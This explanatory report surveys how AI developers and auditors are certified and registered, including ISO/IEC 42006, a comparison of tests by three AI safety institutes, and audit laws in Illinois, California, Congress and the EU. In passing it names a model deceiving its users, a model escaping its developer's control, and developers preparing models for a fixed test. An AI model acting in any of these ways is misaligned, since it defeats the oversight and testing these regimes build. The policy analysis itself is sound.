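The hospital manager still needs to know whether the certificate is real and in force. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the world association for the accreditation of certifiers, created the IAF CertSearch database for this purpose. According to UKAS's *IAF CertSearch*, a buyer can use it to check whether a certificate is valid and whether the certifier is accredited for that standard.

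The IAF later required certifiers to upload their certificates by October 2024. According to Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, the database grew by more than 1.4 million certifications in the year before the deadline, and the total reached over 2.55 million, uploaded by 2,335 certifiers. Johnston runs the company that provides the technology and has an interest in presenting it as a success, but the database's size alone makes it far more useful than a list on which companies post what they like. Subscribers can put a supplier on a watch list and receive an alert if its status changes.

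Not every country enforces the rule that certifiers must upload certificates to the IAF CertSearch database. *Activation of CertSearch Account* (UKAS, 2024) reproduces a UKAS notice reminding its certifiers that uploading was mandatory. But Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it doesn't penalise certifiers that stay out. It warns them that uploading may be unlawful without the client's written consent, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires confidentiality. It also classes ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as particularly sensitive, along with those for information security and parts of the energy industry. A German company's valid AI certificate may therefore be missing from the database, and a buyer shouldn't take its absence as a sign of forgery.

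Germany's objection has some basis in the text of the standard, but a new register could avoid the dispute by making consent to publication a condition of entry. In the meantime, a buyer can ask the certifier for the status and scope of a given certificate. Under 17021-1 the certifier has to provide them, as the form from NABCB confirms, though it can limit access in exceptional cases, such as for security. The STAR Registry entry for Anthropic's certificate leaves out the scope, but a buyer could get it this way.

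### One world body in place of two

Until the end of 2025 there were two world associations, the IAF for certifiers and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies. On 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over the work of both. The IAF ceased operations the same day, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Global ACI has members and stakeholders from 142 countries, and a single recognition arrangement replaces the previous two, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. A single arrangement could suit AI well, since a serious check on a developer would probably combine an audit of the company with laboratory tests of its models.

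The merger is still unfinished. In September 2025, 41 European accreditation bodies demanded changes to the new organisation's statutes, and their association said it would decide whether to withdraw if the changes were not made (DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents*). They wanted national law to take precedence over the organisation's rules and did not want the organisation to compete commercially with its members. By May 2026 a revised constitution addressed both concerns, according to European Accreditation, and a vote was due on 18 June. Germany attended the April meetings as an observer. It had declared its intention to join, but its economy ministry would make the final decision.

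Global ACI has also designed a new mark for certificates, but in August it was still waiting for trademark registrations, according to NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026). The old marks remain valid, so the merger hardly affects a company that already holds a certificate.

### When the law accepts a foreign certificate

Accreditation bodies can agree that a foreign certifier is competent, but they can't make its certificates count under another country's law. Global ACI's arrangement leads to mutual recognition only where a law or a contract refers to it, as DAkkS points out. The Italian hospital group can write such a reference into its purchasing rules immediately, but an Italian regulator would need a legal basis to do the same.

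The EU's carbon border charge shows that signing a mutual recognition agreement doesn't guarantee legal acceptance. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods pay for the emissions from making them, and an independent verifier has to confirm the figures. The law accepts only verifiers accredited by a body in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, according to European Accreditation. UKAS has signed the same multilateral agreement as its EU counterparts, but British verifiers can't rely on UKAS accreditation here and must apply to an EU body. This is because of which accreditation bodies EU lawmakers chose to accept, and it doesn't require any doubt about the verifiers' competence.

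Governments can agree by treaty to accept results from each other's testers. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, the American government designates testers that can check telecommunications equipment against European rules, and the EU accepts their results. European testers can do the same for American rules. A manufacturer in Texas can therefore get European approval from a nearby laboratory. But each side keeps its own requirements, so the product may need two sets of tests even if one laboratory does both. Medical-device regulators have gone further by sharing a single audit through the Medical Device Single Audit Program.

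A treaty can also fail in practice. The 1998 agreement covered electrical safety too, but that part never worked properly because the American workplace safety regulator insisted on approving European laboratories itself.

A similar treaty on AI could let a British auditor check Fernhill against American requirements. The EU's AI Act already allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. An agreement with the United States would be harder to arrange, because the federal government negotiates treaties but states such as Illinois have written the audit requirements for frontier developers. The agreement might have to bind state regulators who took no part in the negotiations.

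### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of AI certifiers

Certifiers have had AI-specific rules since July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006. The standard adds to the requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1 for anyone who certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess those certifiers. Anthropic announced its certificate from Schellman six months earlier, before these rules were final.

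The text that NABCB reproduces sets minimum qualifications for each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three full audits of management systems.

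The team leader should also have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after 2025, three information-security audits can be substituted, so a team leader today may never have worked on an AI audit.

This is a sensible minimum for auditing a company that uses a chatbot to book appointments. It is too little for auditing a frontier developer, because the year of AI experience could have been spent on spam filters. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to understand the technical field it is auditing. The team must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. But the certifier defines how much expertise is enough, and the accreditation body is responsible for noticing if the certifier requires too little.

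The rules on confidential material are better. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it can't do an adequate audit without the material, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. Frontier developers would prefer to keep a lot confidential, so this could be the most important clause in the standard if certifiers are willing to lose business by enforcing it.

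A certifier may not subcontract ISO/IEC 42001 audits or advise its clients for those audits on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also needs insurance or an equivalent arrangement in proportion to its clients' turnover. For a client with turnover in the tens of billions of dollars, that could be expensive enough to keep out small specialist firms, even if they know more about frontier models than the large certifiers do.

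Every certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products. However, ISO expects that a certifier of AI products could use the certificate in its own evaluation to avoid repeating work. That would give Fernhill some credit for its audited procedures if it later applied for a product certificate.

### Accreditation for frontier auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't cover deeper audits of frontier developers. For these, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme with tiers and speciality endorsements. A firm might then be qualified to examine how Fernhill protects its model weights, but not to test whether the model deceives its users. This would suit the current market, in which few organisations can do everything. Buyers would also have to read the accreditation carefully, since two "accredited frontier auditors" could have very different skills.

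One proposal is to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An advantage of this model is that one body could both write and enforce the standards. A conventional accreditation body like UKAS needs an existing standard to assess auditors against, and there is no agreed standard for frontier audits.

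The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also certify auditors. It would have to work hard to meet the principles of ISO/IEC 17011, because its founders would include companies that its auditors examine. Some US states are setting up their own licensing of AI assessors, so an auditor could need several approvals.

Britain is starting with individual professionals before firms. In September 2025 its government published a roadmap for AI assurance, its term for checking and reporting on whether AI systems are trustworthy. Under the plan, a group of professional bodies and other organisations will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later become the basis for certifying or registering AI assurance professionals. The government expected accrediting firms to take longer because the standards were still immature. This order is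 modest but realistic, because a code of ethics doesn't depend on agreement about how to test a model.

Private companies already certify individuals. In August 2026 PECB (2026), a training and certification company, announced that it was the first to gain UKAS accreditation for certifying people who implement and audit AI management systems. The accreditation gives employers an independent reason to take these qualifications seriously, but knowing how to audit against ISO/IEC 42001 falls far short of being able to find a hidden flaw in a frontier model.

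### Three institutes test one model

Accredited laboratories are useful to foreign buyers because two competent laboratories that test the same steel beam should get nearly the same result. When government AI institutes tested the same language model, their results varied more than a buyer would want.

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. One test used grade-school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States', according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software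 extracted the final answer and how much text it allowed the model to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The institutes also used a reading test in which some questions have no answer. They deliberately worded their instructions to the model differently, and the scores were 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. If a certification standard had set the pass mark at 80, Llama would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore, even though none of the institutes had made a mistake.

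The model is now old and both tests were too easy even then, so the scores no longer matter. But the causes of disagreement apply to any model, and testers have even more to decide when they test agents that use tools and work for hours. A standard could reduce the variation by prescribing the instructions, software and scoring, but developers could then prepare their models for the exact test. It may be better for laboratories to try several sets of instructions and report the range of results, an approach the institutes also explored in the pilot.

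Later exercises were less like a comparison between laboratories. The third tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and also covered cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests and sent out guides for judging the results, while the other participants helped translate the tasks and analyse what the agents did. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. This is a good way to learn about testing in many languages, but it mostly doesn't show whether a second institute starting from scratch would have reached the same result.

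*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what all ten members of the network did in its three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating results to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have done so.

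A study of twelve African evaluation projects found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This is a serious obstacle to mutual recognition in AI. A steel laboratory in Nairobi can buy a beam and test it, but an AI laboratory may be unable to test anything without help from the developer or a foreign institute. If only a few wealthy countries can run the tests, other countries will accept their results without having any of their own to offer in return.

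### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed that a new international organisation certify jurisdictions instead of companies. To be certified, Britain would have to show that its rules for AI developers met an international minimum and that it enforced them. British regulators would still oversee Fernhill.

The proposal relies on trade for enforcement. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that contain, or were made with, AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The proposal is modelled partly on aviation, where an international organisation audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

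A list of countries would be much shorter than a list of companies, and the international organisation wouldn't need access to any developer's secrets. Governments may also accept an inspection of their regulator more readily than foreign auditors inside their most valuable companies. But like the model registries, the list wouldn't help the hospital group tell Fernhill from a careless British competitor.

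The bigger problem is that few governments would have the leverage to impose a ban on the United States or China. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, and cutting off either would mean giving up many of the best models and a great deal of hardware. A ban would work well against a small country that offered developers a refuge from regulation, but in practice the scheme would need both the United States and China to join at the start.

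Britain is now trying to get an agreement that includes them. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: humans keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. The G20 summit is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

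Independent checks are the announced aim closest to a register of certified developers, but the announcement doesn't cover who would approve the experts or whether one country would accept another's findings. American support is also doubtful. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

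Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The proposals may matter more than the compact. If they describe tests precisely enough for institutes in different countries to get similar results, a few governments could start accepting each other's evaluations well before the summit.

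## Laws that require AI audits or register AI auditors

An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly safety audit from 2028. California will register AI auditors but will not require frontier developers to hire one. A bill in the US Congress would require audits, license some of the auditors, and override the Illinois requirement. None of these measures would create a public list of developers that have passed an audit.

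### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes for the act of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to undergo the audits, publicly backed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related Californian bill.

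The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies above the same thresholds as New York's list, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later, though The Paypers gives the earlier date as the start of the audits. A company that grows past the thresholds after the requirement begins has 90 days to hire an auditor.

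From January 2028, each of these companies must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only three kinds of incident count: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds for its models, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles models that only its own staff use.

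Under the Illinois act, the auditor must have worked with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of acceptable ones. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and no such standards exist yet for frontier safety. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same company in very different ways, at least in the first few years.

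The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for documents that could help someone build a weapon, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a critical conclusion later. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or hands-on access to models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but would have to persuade the developer, which is also its client.

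Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain each kind of redaction as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer can keep its redactions even if they ask to see the report. The attorney general, who decides whether to sue, may therefore start with only the information available to the public.

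### What the Illinois auditor has to check

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, becomes large enough to fall under the act. Its framework promises two weeks of testing before each release to check whether the model can help with biological weapons, but the auditor finds that Fernhill released one model after three days of testing. The auditor must report this as a material deviation and explain Fernhill's reasons for it, and may recommend improvements. If Fernhill had promised only three days, the auditor would have had no deviation to report, even if three days is far too short.

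ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the same weakness, but Illinois requires the company to publish its rules, so outside experts can at least criticise a three-day test. Breaking the rules can also lead to a fine.

The act requires the audit report to cover compliance and internal controls, which supports a narrow reading of the audit's scope. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, describes AI audits more broadly, as verifying whether measures against risk work. The company's framework must cover how it reviews its own safeguards, so the auditor will see how that review was done, and a conscientious auditor could report in detail on a poor one.

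The audit may also be narrower than Levi and colleagues suggest. They describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the act, but the audit clause refers only to the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in another section. The framework has to cover how a developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor should look at that, but the act doesn't clearly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported them to the state.

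A developer can keep selling its models after a bad audit. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and breaking the company's own framework. These penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue. The embarrassment of having to publish an auditor's criticisms will probably matter more, especially if customers and insurers read them.

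From 2027 Illinois will also publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement, as New York will. A year later, developers will start publishing their audit reports on their own websites. The act does not connect the list to the reports, but the state could easily add a link from each entry to the latest audit. Buyers could then find the reports through one list, which is much of the purpose of a register, but they would still have to read the reports and judge the findings themselves.

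### Which other audits Illinois accepts

The act's section on "interoperability" lets the state recognize compliance with federal rules. The emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the Illinois requirements. The federal measure must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and its requirements for incident reports and independent audits must be at least roughly as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules. If it breaks them, it also violates the Illinois act.

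There is no similar route for an audit under another state's law, a European assessment or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A developer could still ask an auditor to write one report that satisfies several laws, provided it contained everything Illinois requires. The gap matters little while Illinois is the only state that requires frontier audits. It would become a burden if several states passed similar laws with small differences, because each developer would have to work out for itself how to combine their requirements.

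### California's registry of auditors

California's governor signed two connected laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a more select group of auditors to assess AI risk.

California first tried to require audits. Early versions of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, required a yearly independent audit, but the legislature dropped the requirement before passing the law. It also removed an audit requirement from a law on companion chatbots. By July 2026 the state had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a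 framework for deciding who could audit and how. This is why California is now organising the auditors first.

California's *AB 1405*, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. This definition probably excludes much of METR's work inside Anthropic, and also a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 audit unless the company uses it to meet a legal requirement.

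An auditor has to file the following information, which the agency will publish:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services, in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the auditing standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may redact trade secrets.

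The operating procedure could be the most useful item. A developer could compare auditors' methods before choosing one, and a customer who received an audit report could look up how the auditor works. But the law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number. Unlike accreditation, registration mainly involves filing documents and paying a fee. The agency may add professional standards later, but until it does, buyers won't be able to judge much about quality from the list.

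The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It may not audit its own work, so a consultancy that designed Fernhill's safety controls can't audit them a year later. Nobody may work on an audit of a company where they had significant responsibility for the subject being audited within the previous 12 months.

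Individual auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Dropping that ban was unfortunate, because the companies under audit can pay far more than most auditing organizations, and the hope of being hired next month could influence an auditor almost as much as an offer today.

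The law also requires the audit report to list anything within the agreed scope that the auditor didn't assess, along with any serious gaps in the evidence or access it received. This partly answers Desai's complaint about favourable reports from narrow audits, since a reader would see what the auditor had left out. However, the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it.

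Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. It will keep complaints for as long as the auditor is registered, plus ten years. The law doesn't require the agency to show complaints on the public list, so a developer could choose an auditor without knowing that it has several unresolved complaints.

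Licensed accountants must also register, but they satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds a violation, the state accountancy board investigates them. This spares accountants from following two similar sets of rules, but it gives less assurance of technical competence, because their standards require competence in general terms and were not written with frontier models in mind.

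### The auditors that California will designate

SB 813 introduces the independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which gives the law's text and earlier digests. Applicants will submit the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest, and set procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

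This is closer to accreditation than AB 1405, because the state will judge whether an applicant meets its criteria. The law requires the agency to publish those criteria but doesn't expressly require a list of the organisations that meet them. Such a list would be an obvious addition. Since an IVO is a type of AI auditor, the registry could mark which of its auditors are IVOs.

The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two standards, one for complying with the law and an advanced one for systems that were substantially safer than the law required. IVOs would have assessed companies against the advanced standard, which could have become the basis for a meaningful certificate. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for everything from healthcare to transport. The final law has no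 commission and leaves the agency to identify standards that others have written. This is easier to manage, but California must wait for someone else to write a good standard for frontier developers.

To avoid repeated work under SB 813, the agency should, where practicable, also allow the use of reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements if they also meet California's. This clause applies only to "this section", which deals with designating IVOs. It could spare an auditor from preparing new documents for its application, but it probably doesn't oblige California to accept a developer's Illinois audit. The clause is still a helpful precedent for later laws that do require audits.

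SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. It also disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system or model, and AB 1405 disclaims state endorsement of auditors. California will therefore have a list of auditors but not a list of certified developers. If Fernhill advertises that "a California-registered auditor" examined it, the hospital group learns that the auditor filed its registration paperwork, but would have to read the report to find out what the auditor concluded.

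Illinois's first audits begin on the day that California's criteria for IVOs are due, and California's registry may not open until a year later. The first Illinois auditors will therefore start without either. In later years, an Illinois developer could hire a Californian IVO and cite its designation as evidence of competence, but Illinois hasn't promised to accept it. Virginia has passed a law to study the subject first.

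### How much legal protection an audit should give

Under the first version of SB 813, California's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If a certified model injured someone, its developer would have had a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Within weeks the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). The January 2026 version, which introduced a state commission and IVOs, dropped the presumption.

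To see the difference, suppose Fernhill's model puts the wrong drug name in a letter, and a patient takes the drug and becomes seriously ill. The patient sues Fernhill for negligence.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | What the patient would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification of the model is a complete defence | Prove intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care | Produce enough evidence to overcome the presumption |
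| September 2026, as enacted | An audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Prove carelessness in the usual way and respond to whatever the audit shows |

Certification under the early versions would have been voluntary, and supporters reasoned that developers had little reason to pay for a demanding outside examination, and to fix any problems it revealed, unless they got something in return. Legal protection could be very valuable to a company that expects lawsuits, and it costs the state almost nothing. The Office of Sen. McNerney presented the bill as voluntary standards with legal protections for the companies that met them. Certified developers would also have had to show "heightened care", so in theory the public would have received safer products in exchange for giving up some right to sue.

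Critics replied that protection from lawsuits removes one of the main reasons to be careful. The Judiciary Committee's analysis made this point and added that injured people would have to bear losses that weren't their fault. It also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself and expected only a handful of organisations to qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who usually disagree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

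The critics were right about the complete defence, because it would have protected a developer even when the certifier had done a poor job. That is when an injured person most needs a court to look at the facts. The attorney general could have revoked the designation of a certifier whose certified model caused significant harm, but too late to help the patient in the example. The presumption was a more reasonable compromise, because the patient could have overcome it by showing that the certifier never tested drug names. It would still have been generous to developers when nobody knew how good the certifiers would be.

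The final rule lets a court give a thorough audit more weight than a shallow one, but it gives developers much less reason to volunteer for an audit. An audit that found serious problems could help the patient, and Cooley warns its clients that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and investigations. A developer worried about this might prefer not to find out about problems. Illinois avoids this by making the audit compulsory, which is a good argument for requiring audits at least until the rewards for volunteering are larger.

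### The federal FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, put forward the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had worked with him on an earlier draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two kinds of outside examination, which apply to companies of different sizes. It uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but also takes account of how much companies spend on AI:

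- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

Counting expenditure is sensible. A company that has spent $2 billion on training models but has earned only $100 million would escape the Illinois law, although its models could be as dangerous as an established competitor's.

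The proposal would require every large developer to hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit. Its wording closely follows the Illinois act, and the auditor would likewise check whether the company followed its own framework. It improves on that act by explicitly giving the auditor access to staff and systems, and by having the US Department of Commerce set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't write a lenient one for itself.

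Very large developers would also need ongoing assessment by a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, whereas an Illinois audit largely does not assess adequacy. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

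This test would be very hard to apply. If an IVO expects a model to produce benefits worth $20 billion a year and sees a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, the expected yearly loss is $10 billion and the model passes. A second IVO might estimate the chance at 3%, which raises the expected loss to $30 billion, and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk of this kind from a 3% one. The test would also permit more danger from a more profitable or useful model, even if the people who would suffer in a catastrophe aren't the ones who benefit. Federal assessment rules could reduce disagreement between IVOs, but they couldn't supply the evidence needed to estimate such risks accurately.

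The bill deals well with the speed at which models change. An IVO would report to the developer and the government simultaneously, at least every six months. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. It would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model. However, the only reports developers would have to publish are the regular ones, in redacted form, so the public could go on reading a favourable report for months after the IVO had privately withdrawn its main finding.

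To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with the technology. The government would revoke the licence if the plan proved misleading, the IVO departed from it in an important way, its independence weakened or its methods became obsolete. The government would also revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer hadn't carried out, which gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find.

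The bill protects the assessor from lawsuits and leaves the developer exposed, the reverse of the first version of SB 813. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless wilful misconduct by the IVO had caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Some protection is probably necessary, because a claim for billions of dollars would bankrupt any specialist firm, and few would enter the business without protection. But the bill also protects IVOs from claims over ordinary carelessness, so the main penalty for poor work would be the loss of their licence.

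The Department of Commerce would publish a list of large frontier developers that had filed disclosure statements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls this list a public registry. Like the New York and Illinois lists, the registry wouldn't have to include what an auditor or IVO had found.

States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" arguably spares existing state laws, but the summary from Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The Illinois audit requirement would therefore almost certainly be blocked. AB 1405 and SB 813 are more likely to survive, because AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors and SB 813 is voluntary. California could end up with a registry of frontier safety auditors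 but no power to require audits in that field, though the auditors could still audit companies under other state laws.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if the new Congress passed it quickly, the government would still have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The first Illinois audits would probably come sooner, if the federal law allowed them to go ahead.

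### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU already has a system for approving private assessors, called *notified bodies*, and giving their certificates legal force. National authorities designate these organisations to check products against EU law, and the European Commission gives each one an identification number and publishes a list of them. Manufacturers of medical devices and lifts have used notified bodies for decades, and the AI Act extends their use to some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

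The extension is limited. AI inside a product that a notified body must already assess, such as many medical devices, will go through the AI checks as part of the existing procedure. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, the provider assesses its own system. The main exception is biometric identification, but even there the provider can assess its own system if it fully follows the official European standards. A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for biometric identification systems and up to five for AI in regulated products, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

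The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official standards were running late, and without them providers and notified bodies would have had no settled text to work from.

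Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models such as Fernhill's. The Commission supervises the developers of these models directly, and outside evaluators are involved mainly through the voluntary code of practice. If a manufacturer built Fernhill's model into a diagnostic device, a notified body would examine the device. It might ask Fernhill for documents about the model, but the certificate would belong to the manufacturer and cover only that device.

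The act also sets up an EU database in which providers register many of their high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. If a notified body has issued a certificate, the entry must include the body's name, the certificate's number and expiry date, and whether the system is still on the market. That is much more than the STAR Registry shows for Anthropic. But providers will have assessed most of the systems in the database themselves, so few entries will include certificate details.

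## How aviation, medical devices and cloud services share one audit

No AI law has yet produced an audit that several regulators or customers rely on. Airlines, medical-device regulators and US government agencies have shared audits for years, with mixed results.

### Airlines check their partners through IATA

Airlines often codeshare, meaning one airline sells seats on a flight that another operates. The seller has to trust that the other airline is safe, so airlines used to audit their partners themselves, and an airline with many partners went through much the same audit many times. In September 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the main trade association for airlines, launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) so that one audit could serve every partner. IATA has required its members to pass the audit since 2006, and the three global airline alliances require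 it too, according to AirlineRatings.

IATA writes the standard, with help from aviation regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia. The manual contains 916 requirements (IATA, 2026). Auditors examine an airline's procedures and documents every two years but do not inspect its aircraft, according to *IATA Operational Safety Audit*. Traditionally, the airline has hired and paid an audit firm approved by IATA. In a sister programme for companies that provide ground services at airports, IATA recruits and trains the auditors itself. These companies pay for the audits, and airlines pay a subscription to read the reports.

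Anyone can look up an airline on the IOSA registry, which had 449 entries in May 2026, including 94 airlines outside IATA. The full audit report is not public. IATA says that it stores the report but the airline owns it, and that other airlines, regulators and companies have to request a copy. Refusals seem to be rare. An IATA representative said at a US government forum in 2010 that releasing the report was nearly always in the audited airline's interest (Flight Safety Foundation, 2010).

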